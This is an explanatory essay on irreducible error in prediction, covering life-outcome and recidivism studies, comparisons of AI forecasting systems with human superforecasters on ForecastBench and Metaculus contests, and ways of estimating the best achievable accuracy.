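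Other facts already existed but were missing from the survey. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. Her average grade was 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. The survey also recorded some facts too coarsely. Hennessey said at nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, below the predicted 2.71.

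The stories don't show how much of the error came from each source. Families looking back on a bad year will naturally find a cause for it, and other children may have lost a parent without their grades suffering. Choosing children with surprising grades also makes dramatic events seem more common than they are. But Lundberg and colleagues report that the interviews did not uncover a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Each child seemed to need different ones. For example, one boy's landlord built him a gym in the basement, and it would not make sense to ask every family about that in a survey.

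### Diagnosis and prognosis

Lola's neighbour and the death of Bella's father differ in the way that diagnosis and prognosis differ in medicine. A diagnosis concerns something already true of the patient, such as whether a lump is cancerous, so better scans and better readers can in principle remove almost all the error. The remaining error comes from faulty tests and from borderline cases on which competent doctors disagree.

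A prognosis predicts a future event, such as whether a cancer will return within five years. Suppose it returns in 20% of patients. A doctor who knows only this can achieve an expected Brier score of 0.16 at best. If a new blood test divides the patients into two equal groups, with risks of 5% and 35%, the lowest achievable expected score falls to about 0.14. The test helps doctors decide whom to watch closely, but most of the error remains.

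A prognosis can depend partly on facts about the patient that already exist but that nobody has detected. If a few cancer cells survived an operation, a sensitive enough test could find them, but whether they grow may depend on later infections, treatments and accidents. Similarly, a parent's sudden death may have been impossible to foresee from a questionnaire, but a heart scan years earlier might have revealed an unusually high risk. An AI system could therefore greatly improve medical prediction by finding such facts, while still making only modest progress with patients whose future depends mostly on later events.

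### Larger samples and new kinds of data

Hüllermeier and Waegeman observed that adding facts about each person can make a model harder to fit. Lundberg and colleagues point out that adding more people to the data makes the patterns easier to learn but doesn't lower the irreducible error.

*Adolescent outcomes and opportunities in a Canadian province* (2014) used only six family characteristics to predict outcomes for 105,438 adolescents in Manitoba. The Challenge had far fewer people and many more variables. The study's R² for language arts achievement was 0.20, almost the same as the Challenge's best result for grades. Health was much harder to predict. The two school results are not strictly comparable, because the outcomes and countries differ, but they suggest that a few broad facts about a family hold much of the information that researchers have extracted so far.

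Government and company records might cover more people and include more facts about them. Lundberg and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Savcisens and colleagues that used sequences of life events to predict later outcomes. Lundberg and colleagues caution that facts collected for administrative purposes may be less useful than answers to well-chosen survey questions, and they regard the accuracy of such predictions as an open question.

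Written text is another source of information for prediction. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and found that language models predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. Essays evidently contain information that is hard to record in a survey. The result held in a smaller group of 1,618 people with complete records, although accuracy varied more, and it may not apply to children at school today. It is also partly a diagnosis rather than a forecast, because a child's ability already affects how she writes, although much of her education is still to come.

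Some apparent exceptions to the pattern of low accuracy disappear on new cases. In *Predictors of Preschool Neurodevelopmental Outcomes and Trajectories* (2026), a model using 50 facts about South African children perfectly separated those whose development recovered from those whose development was stable, but it was tested on the same data used to build it. A version using only the eight most useful facts, tested on children whose data had not been used to build it, correctly identified about 75% of those who recovered but only about half of those who were stable. Randomly labelling 75% of children as likely to recover would identify the same share of those who recovered and 25% of the stable group, so the model did better than chance, but by much less than the first result implied.

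*Hidden Markov Trajectories of Early-Adolescent Media Overdependence* (2025) reports more successful predictions of which children would remain at high risk of depending too heavily on digital media. When the program scored one high-risk child and one other child, both new to it, it gave the high-risk child the higher score 84% of the time. It flagged 82% of the high-risk children, but only 31% of the children it flagged were at high risk.

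These figures imply that about 14 children in every 100 were at high risk. The program would flag about 11 of them, along with 25 others. Its Brier score was 0.13, slightly worse than the score of about 0.12 from giving every child the same 14% chance. The program therefore ranked children well but produced poor probability estimates. Recalibrating those estimates could improve its Brier score considerably without any new information about the children.

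### Predicting who will reoffend

Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS, which used 137 facts about a defendant, predicted reoffending no better than a formula that used two. This is good evidence that the extra facts, as COMPAS used them, added little. It doesn't rule out better predictions from other information, such as whether the defendant has found a job and a place to live, or how he is getting on with his family.

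The way courts measure reoffending can also limit accuracy. Records usually show who was arrested or charged again, so a person who commits another crime without being caught is counted as not having reoffended. Even someone who could foresee every crime would therefore appear to make mistakes when judged against these records. Predicting arrests is a somewhat different task, because arrests also depend on where the police patrol.

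People can fall short of even a low ceiling on accuracy. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and others that replacing judges with a machine-learning model in bail decisions could cut the number of people held before trial by 40% without increasing crime. The estimate is uncertain, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, and judges may care about things other than crime. If it is even roughly right, judges working alone do much worse than a model can with the available records.

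## AI and human accuracy at forecasting world events

By late 2026, the best AI systems predicted world events a few weeks or months ahead about as accurately as the best human forecasters. These systems combine one or more language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with web search, instructions and a method for merging several answers into one probability. Their record is the most direct test so far of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events.

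### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions about future events, so no system can have learned the answers in training.

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. Doing well on them depends mostly on looking up figures and working out base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often require judgement about an event with few precedents.

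Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, reports that the benchmark's 39 superforecasters answered a single set of questions once, on 21 July 2024. AI systems are compared with the median of their forecasts. Newer systems answer newer questions, none of which the superforecasters answered, so a difference in raw Brier scores might only reflect which questions were easier.

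For market questions, ForecastBench allows for this by subtracting the error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score on the same questions

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market. On the 57 of their market questions that have been settled, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. An AI system that scored 0.07 on easier questions, on which the market scored 0.08, would have a better raw score than the superforecasters but a worse adjusted score of −0.01.

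Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute has to infer their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them. If a model's error doubles from one month's questions to a later month's, the later questions were probably harder. But the model's knowledge also goes out of date, which makes every new question look harder than it is. The Institute therefore stops using a model for this purpose a year after its training data end.

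According to Dominus, the Institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. Rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with true ability, compared with 0.64 for rankings by unadjusted Brier score. A simulation can't show whether markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, today's systems face a harder comparison than the superforecasters did.

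### From a human lead to a statistical tie

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points in January 2026. That gap equals about a year of AI progress, since scores improved from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, to 0.102 for an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 a year later.

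Bastani and his colleagues extended the trend and expected AI to match human forecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Separate projections gave June for dataset questions and August for market questions. A system that matched humans on both halves of the test would also match them overall, so these dates are inconsistent and the projections were evidently rough.

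The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, a little earlier than expected. The one-sided p-value for the gap between the leading system, Cassi AI's, and the superforecasters was 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

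A high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, because the test can easily miss a small difference. The Institute acknowledges this and adds that its statistical link to 2024 becomes less reliable with time and that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. It describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 compared with their −0.0173. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table that the Institute considers fairly stable.

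The published scores make the change since spring look more dramatic than it was. ForecastBench now converts scores to a Brier Index, on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. On market questions, the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, but trailed by 75.6 to 76.6 in August. Their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. Dominus attributes the drop to the conversion, which adds the market's average error over all questions so far, because that average had risen. AI performance had therefore improved by more than the 0.8 points shown on the index.

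### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among several hundred entrants. In the spring, people had taken the top two places and an AI system had come third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in early July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that an AI system would win the summer Cup.

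The questions covered subjects such as the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether a US state or EU country would restrict data centres. Entrants could update their forecasts, and they earned more points the closer they were to the right answer and the longer they stayed close. This suits programs, which can keep checking the news every hour.

The winner of a contest with about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants is usually both skilled and lucky, so several AI systems near the top are better evidence of AI forecasting skill than one in first place. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the winning AI system's result, because it was also leading a separate contest between AI systems at the time. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built it in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, so beating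 them does not show that a system could beat a team of professionals. The next Cup runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

### Ten professionals against ten bots

FutureEval, a series of Metaculus tournaments, provides a better-controlled comparison of AI systems ("bots") with Metaculus's Pro Forecasters. Metaculus chooses the Pro Forecasters for their records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Both groups answer the same questions at about the same time, so the comparison needs no adjustment for difficulty.

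According to Metaculus's report on its spring 2026 season, ten Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined the Pros' answers into one team forecast and did the same for ten bots, which it chose by their results on a separate set of questions. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have favored lucky bots and made the bot team look better than it was.

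On a question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last row of the table comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
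| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

If the Pros gave a 70% chance to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 to the bots giving it 69.8%. The Pros have never lost a season, but their lead in the last two was too small to distinguish from luck. In spring, the Pros were more accurate on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

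Nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. The bots' combined forecast is more competitive than individual bots' forecasts because averaging removes errors that differ from bot to bot. Adding weaker bots eventually makes the combined forecast worse, and a team of all 274 entrants in summer scored −12.08.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can check most of its points against the published results.

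Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that ForecastBench compares improving machines with people who last took part in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes the problem and planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026, though no results seem to have appeared by the start of December. FutureEval avoids the problem by using current forecasters. Good Judgment cited FutureEval in July to support its argument, because Metaculus had reported that the Pros led "by a large margin" in every season. That was true of the seasons up to mid-2025, but Metaculus has since published the two near-ties.

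The company also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better than individuals. This is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but using the median of 39 people's forecasts recovers some of what a team would gain. A reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute complained of the opposite bias, because the benchmark compares a single AI model with a crowd. Most of the objection again does not apply to FutureEval, because the Pros can talk to each other and both sides enter as teams.

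Some superforecasters worry that a benchmark that tests many AI systems every two weeks will eventually produce a winner by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one of them. This is a good reason to distrust a narrow win, but chance is a less persuasive explanation for systems from several companies reaching about the same level within a few months. The concern also doesn't apply to FutureEval's bot team.

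The objection about the choice of questions is harder to answer. Good Judgment points out that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, are about data. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations where data are scarce, and it has not found language models equal to its forecasters on such questions, though it acknowledges that its sample is small. FutureEval includes questions on geopolitics and elections, but also on topics such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Because its overall score combines these, humans could be ahead on the questions that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind without the score showing it.

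Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they gave it a 100% chance, while the chance implied by market prices stayed in the low 90s.

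One such success is weak evidence of good judgement. If the market probability of a cut was 92%, the market's Brier score was 0.0064 and the superforecasters' was zero. A forecaster who always rounded 92% up to 100% would beat the market by that much most of the time, but would do worse by far more whenever the less likely outcome occurred. The Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year, so it would take a long time to distinguish good judgement from overconfidence.

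### Whether anyone beats the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system might score well by copying that price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

The Institute runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus found that they typically score 68.1 on the Brier Index with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always saying 50%. If they had submitted the price unchanged, they would have scored about 70.9, so on average their own reasoning made the forecasts worse.

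Dominus tested whether anyone improves on the market price by examining 527 entries, each with at least 50 settled market questions. For each entry, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples of its questions, with repeats allowed, and calculated the average adjusted score of each sample. An entry that beat the market in nearly all of its samples probably did not do so by luck.

By this test, 442 entries were clearly worse than the market and only two looked clearly better: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017).

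Two successes out of 527 are weak evidence, because if every entry had been exactly as good as the market, about 13 would have appeared to beat it by chance at the usual threshold. Dominus therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. With 527 tests, a single winner needs a p-value below about 0.0001, two winners need p-values below about 0.0002, and so on. None of the entries passed, including those from the superforecasters.

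Some entrants may still have beaten the market. With 2,000 samples, the smallest p-value the method can produce is 0.0005, so the correction would have ruled out any group of fewer than six winners, however good they were. The test was also stricter than Dominus implies. He writes that no entry demonstrably beat the price it was shown, but the adjusted scores use the price on the due date, ten days later. That later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the price shown, and an entrant could match it only by looking it up.

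The correction is also too strict for the superforecasters. It guards against picking the luckiest of many entries after seeing the results, but the Institute chose the superforecasters as its standard before anyone knew how they would do. Their uncorrected p-value of 0.017 is therefore reasonable evidence that they were slightly better than the market. Dominus makes the same case for Cassi's system, because the Institute had singled it out three weeks earlier. That argument is less convincing, since the Institute singled the system out because it led the table, which was based largely on the same questions.

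Copying market prices is a poor explanation for the tie at the top between Cassi's system and the superforecasters, because both saw the prices and both scored better than the prices alone. Cassi's system has a language model review its forecast when it differs widely from the price, as a sensible person would.

The small margins fit the view that market prices contain little reducible error, but they may also reflect the choice of questions. Half the questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and nobody can improve much on a 98% forecast for a nearly certain event. The average entry performed best relative to the market where the price was near 50%. A benchmark with more questions priced near 50% would separate good forecasters from the market more clearly.

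### What forecasting systems do better

The main advantage of AI systems is how much material they can process. A forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen writes in Telling the Future (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For one question in a recent Cup, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in the electoral board's Amharic documents. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

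A person could have done either of these things but probably would not have bothered for one question among fifty. In practice, the system therefore had a larger information set, which lowers the error floor. Some companies deliberately enlarge this set. Mantic, a British start-up, gives its system paywalled data, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past accuracy so that its system can rely on the more accurate ones.

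The Preseen forecaster now thinks AI's lack of life experience matters less than he once believed. He had expected AI to struggle without the sense people develop of how things usually turn out, but he now thinks they often use that sense in place of analysis they don't have time to do. A system with more time can look up how often governments have survived a similar crisis, for example, where a person would rely on a feeling.

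Bots also forecast better when they reason for longer. In spring 2026 Metaculus entered eight pairs of bots that were identical except that one bot in each pair spent longer reasoning, and that bot scored better in all eight pairs. Some of the faster bots' error was therefore reducible without changing their instructions or news sources. People may not have the same kind of error, because most of these bots were well below the level of the Pros.

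Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available on an earlier date and checking how a change in its instructions affects its forecasts. People can't practise this way because they can't forget what happened. The method provides some of the fast feedback that helped programs master chess. However, the system may have picked up hints of the outcome in training, and developers can test it only against the one history that occurred.

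The systems also have obvious faults. They cannot open some web pages that people read easily, they are sometimes overconfident, and they occasionally misapply probability or miss a connection that other forecasters make. The Preseen forecaster thinks the simpler faults are a sign that AI is not yet close to its own limit. He has a stake in the product, but his reasoning is sound, because a system that cannot open a relevant document has not used all the obtainable information.

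### Where the evidence is thin

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions that resolve within a few months. In November 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten discussed the gaps in the evidence with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute and described four kinds of question on which AI is largely untested or has done badly.

Conditional questions are about how likely one event is if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. About a year earlier, the Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The staff thought AI had since improved but was still worse than the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

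Causal questions are harder still, because a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose a recession makes voters turn to the opposition and then continues after the election. The economy would then be more likely to do badly if the opposition won, even if its victory did no harm. Nobody can rerun a real election, so the Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can observe both the effect of the change and the range of outcomes. It is uncertain how well the results apply to real politics.

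Superforecasters and AI systems have underestimated AI progress year after year, according to Alexander, who mentions a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. One explanation is that forecasters usually start from a base rate, which fails when a technology is improving unusually fast. Another is that the errors come from a single misjudgement about the pace of progress, which would make dozens of related forecasts wrong together. Either way, people and AI systems can have the same average score on general questions and still share a large error on one subject.

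There is almost no evidence on how well AI makes long-range forecasts, because they take so long to check. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. Skill appears to extend how far ahead people can forecast. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Whether AI could extend this further is unknown.

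### How Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction stands

The prediction has not yet been disproved, since no published comparison shows AI meaningfully outperforming a team of trained people. If *AI is Not Normal Technology* meant that events had already falsified the forecasting claim, it was premature. The Cup result is too weak to refute the prediction, because luck matters a lot in a single short contest and the people who entered were not necessarily the best forecasters.

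The prediction that irreducible error will keep AI from outperforming good human forecasters has not yet had a hard test. AI was worse than good forecasters until it matched them a few months ago, in 2026, so the prediction could not have failed before then, whether or not a ceiling existed. A tie would be expected if both have reached the limit set by irreducible error, but also if AI is improving steadily and happens to be passing the human level now.

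The bot team's score rose from −20 in mid-2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The last gain was small enough to look like a levelling off, but the uncertainty in each season's score is several times larger than that gain, so the trend is still unclear. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that single AI models with a standard set of instructions would pass the Pros by mid-2027. If so, specially built systems would pass them sooner.

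The result is also hard to judge because "meaningfully" is vague. If the bots had been three points better than the Pros, giving 72% to outcomes that the Pros gave 70%, the difference would more likely than not have gone undetected in either season of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call such a lead meaningless, but it might matter to a trader who places thousands of bets.

Alexander wrote in July 2026 that a year would give a good idea of whether AI was levelling off and that two years should be decisive. A clear and growing AI lead over teams like the Pros would refute the prediction. A long tie would be weaker evidence in its favor, because the professionals may be using AI themselves and a shortage of feedback could keep both sides below the ceiling.

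The amount of disagreement between human and AI forecasts would help to distinguish these cases. If people and AI systems were both close to the best possible forecast, they would give nearly the same probability to each event. If they had equal Brier scores but one typically said 60% where the other said 80%, averaging their forecasts would lower that score by 0.01, so some of the error that seemed irreducible could in fact be reduced.

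## Estimating how much better a perfect forecaster could be

If AI systems and professional forecasters perform equally well for years, it could be because both are close to the best possible accuracy. Checking this would require knowing the best possible score, which no record of forecasts and outcomes contains. A candidate who wins an election might have had a 55% chance or a 95% chance, and nobody can rerun the election to find out which.

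A longer record doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, and 70 of them happen. She is well calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.21 whether the events were like tosses of the bent coin or 70 of them were certain to happen and the other 30 certain not to. The lowest score any forecaster could expect is 0.21 in the first case and zero in the second.

A record shows that the floor is no higher than the best score anyone has achieved, if it has enough questions to rule out luck. It is much harder to find out how far below that score the floor lies. Catt proposes an "exploitation ratio" to measure how fully a method uses the available information, but acknowledges that forecasters generally can't reach the limit because they don't know the true probabilities. Researchers have tried to estimate the floor in four main ways.

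### Rerunning the same situation

The most direct way to estimate how well a perfect forecaster could do is to repeat the same situation and count the results, as Music Lab did with eight copies of a song market. The Forecasting Research Institute is working towards this with Freeciv, a strategy game it also uses to study causal questions.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) stops each game at turn 60 and gives forecasters a report on it. One report has about 300 lines of text and six maps. The forecasters then answer questions about later turns, such as whether a civilization called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The rest of the game determines the correct answers.

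So far, a single continuation settles each question, as a single history does in the real world. Lee and colleagues suggest continuing each position many times with different random numbers. If Komi passed 25 cities in 70 of 100 continuations, its estimated chance would be about 70%, with a standard error of just under 5 percentage points, and the lowest possible expected Brier score on that question would be about 0.21.

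Even without reruns, the results show that language models have plenty of reducible error in this game. On yes-or-no questions, nine models had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. Their combined average worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. People also did poorly in a ten-person trial. Their combined forecast of quantities such as the number of cities was no better than assigning equal probability to each of the five possible ranges.

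Rerunning a saved game can give the wrong floor, because reloading restores the complete state of the game, including facts that the report leaves out. The frequency of an outcome over 100 continuations estimates its chance given that complete state, and a forecaster who has only the report usually can't be as accurate as someone who knows that chance. To find the floor for that forecaster, researchers would have to rerun many different games that produce the same report. Freeciv's computer opponents also follow fixed rules, so a floor measured there would not show how predictable real governments are.

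### Disagreement among people who label the same picture

For questions about something already true, researchers can ask many people and see how often they disagree. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use this to estimate the Bayes error rate, the lowest possible rate of wrong answers. If 45 of 50 people say that a blurry photograph shows an animal and five say it shows a vehicle, the method takes the chance of an animal to be 90%, so even the best program would be wrong about such photographs 10% of the time. The estimated floor is the average minority share:

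estimated floor = (1/n) × Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ)

Here n is the number of photographs and cᵢ is the share of people who chose the first of the two answers for photograph i.

Ishida and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, each labeled by about 50 people. A neural network called Vision Transformer had a lower error rate than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible. They first suspected that it had done well because some test pictures were also in its training data, but its error rate was still below the estimated minimum on new test pictures.

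Ishida and colleagues' explanation was that the two sets of labels were based on different information. The creators of CIFAR-10 had found the pictures by searching the internet for particular words and then shrunk them to 32 by 32 pixels. The 50 people saw only the shrunken versions, so they disagreed about some pictures whose originals were clear. When the researchers graded the network against those people's answers instead, its error rate was about equal to the estimated floor or slightly above it.

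The estimated floor also tends to be too low when few people label each picture. With one label per picture, there is no disagreement to measure, so the estimate is always zero. If two people label a picture on which opinion is evenly split, they will agree half the time, and the estimate will average 25% when the true figure is 50%.

Calibrating the labels does not guarantee a good estimate either. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives the example of a method that assigns every picture a 50% chance of showing an animal. If half the pictures do, the method is perfectly calibrated and implies an error floor of 50%, even if a careful observer could label every picture correctly. The forecaster who gave 70% to all 100 events could mislead people in the same way.

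Ishida and colleagues also estimated how well anyone could predict which papers ICLR, a machine-learning conference, would accept. They converted reviewers' scores into probabilities of acceptance and estimated that the lowest achievable error rate was between 6.8% and 9.6% for the years 2017 to 2023. These estimates assume that the organizers' decisions depend only on the scores and chance. Someone who had also read the reviewers' discussion might predict the borderline cases better.

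Disagreement is an even less reliable guide to future events. If 80% of commentators expect a government to survive a vote, its chance of surviving is not necessarily 80%. They may agree because they relied on the same newspaper and made the same mistake.

### Extrapolating from ever larger models

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and researchers measure their error by log loss. Larger models trained on more text have lower losses, but each further increase helps less. Researchers fit a curve to the results and estimate the floor from the level at which the curve would flatten out:

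loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates E with the conditional entropy of the text, which a larger model or more training text cannot reduce.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula in 2022 to results from more than 400 models and estimated E at 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the results from a published graph and obtained 1.82. The estimates differed mainly because the original fitting program had stopped before it found the best curve. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports estimates of 1.89 to 1.91 from 217 of the results.

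A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.9 to choosing among 6.7. The correction also changes how much room for improvement appears to remain. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built using their findings, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its reducible loss was 0.23 by their formula, but only 0.16 by the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted.

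Even with careful fitting, curves that match the same results about equally well can give very different predictions. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of results and looked for other curves that fitted them at least as well as the one found by the standard method. When extended to 300 times the computing power of the largest model in each set, the curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in how much computing power they predicted a given loss would require. Imperfect fitting caused some of this difference, but in an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

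The choice of formula can matter even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits a different one to models trained on computer code and obtains a floor near zero. It argues that most long passages in the training data are unique, so each has only one recorded continuation and what comes next seems certain. But a single outcome isn't enough to infer a probability, because another programmer could have continued the same passage differently.

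Some evidence suggests that the floor is above zero for ordinary text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving E out of the formula for six models made the squared error of the fit almost ten times as large and changed the estimated rate of improvement by nearly a factor of two.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. If the extrapolation is right, about 7% of that loss is reducible. However, the floor was not measured, and the model's measured loss shows only that the floor is at most 0.638.

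Extrapolating AI's scores on world events would be even riskier. Researchers can train hundreds of language models and test them on billions of words, but Metaculus has compared bots with professionals for only a few seasons, typically with about a hundred questions each.

### When a market, a poll and a formula agree

If very different methods reach about the same accuracy, they may all be close to the lowest error possible. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared prediction markets with polls and simple formulas for American football, baseball and films in *Prediction Without Markets*. They chose sport and films because both offer many events to test and have large, well-established markets. In 2008, for example, gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football.

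For football, Goel and colleagues used 7,152 professional games played from 1978 to 2008. Their formula for the chance that the home team wins was

0.58 + (R_A − R_B)/2

where 0.58 is the share of games that home teams win, and R_A and R_B are the shares of their last 16 games that the home and away teams won. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors won eight, the formula gives the home team a chance of about 70%. For 19,633 baseball games, they used the same formula with 0.54 and each team's last 162 games.

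One study predicted the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films from the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches for each film in the week before it opened. It compared these predictions with those of the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money.

The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. For win probabilities, this is the square root of the Brier score. The last column shows the RMSE of a forecaster who knows only the average, such as how often home teams win.

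| | Market | Simple formula | Average only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: final margin, in points | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Football: chance of a home win | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Baseball: chance of a home win | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Films: logarithm of revenue | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.90 |

The formula's error was 3% larger than the market's for football margins and 6% larger for films. In baseball, the two errors were equal to two decimal places. Polls also did well. An online football contest, with 1.4 million predictions over eight years, had an error only 1% larger than the market's. Goel and colleagues also paid 100 people 3 cents a prediction, whether or not they knew anything about football, and averaged the answers of those who said they were confident. These averages were less well calibrated than the market but had an RMSE of 0.47.

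They also looked for obvious mistakes in the football market by adjusting its predictions for the teams involved, but the adjustments made no difference to the error. This is better evidence of a limit than the agreement between the research teams in the Fragile Families Challenge, who all worked from one survey. Gamblers can use any information they find, and they have a financial reason to look for it.

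Agreement between forecasting methods can still mislead when they all lack the same facts. A company's sales managers might make similar forecasts because none has heard about a problem in the factory. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010), in *Corporate prediction markets*, found that markets among employees at Google, Ford and a third firm had a mean squared error as much as 25% lower than that of the firms' experts. This is equivalent to a 13% reduction in RMSE, about twice the film market's advantage over the formula.

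### Reeves and Alexander on the height of the ceiling

Reeves predicts that AI will become at most slightly superhuman at forecasting. His reason, given on AGI Friday in July 2026, is that most events people care about are roughly as hard to predict as next month's weather, and that even a superintelligence could do little better than a simple rule such as giving the stronger team a 60% chance.

In a footnote, Reeves limits his prediction to the next couple of years and allows that it may not hold for an actual superintelligence. This fits poorly with his main argument, which attributes nearly all the remaining error to chaos. If that is right, a superintelligence with the same information could not remove the error either.

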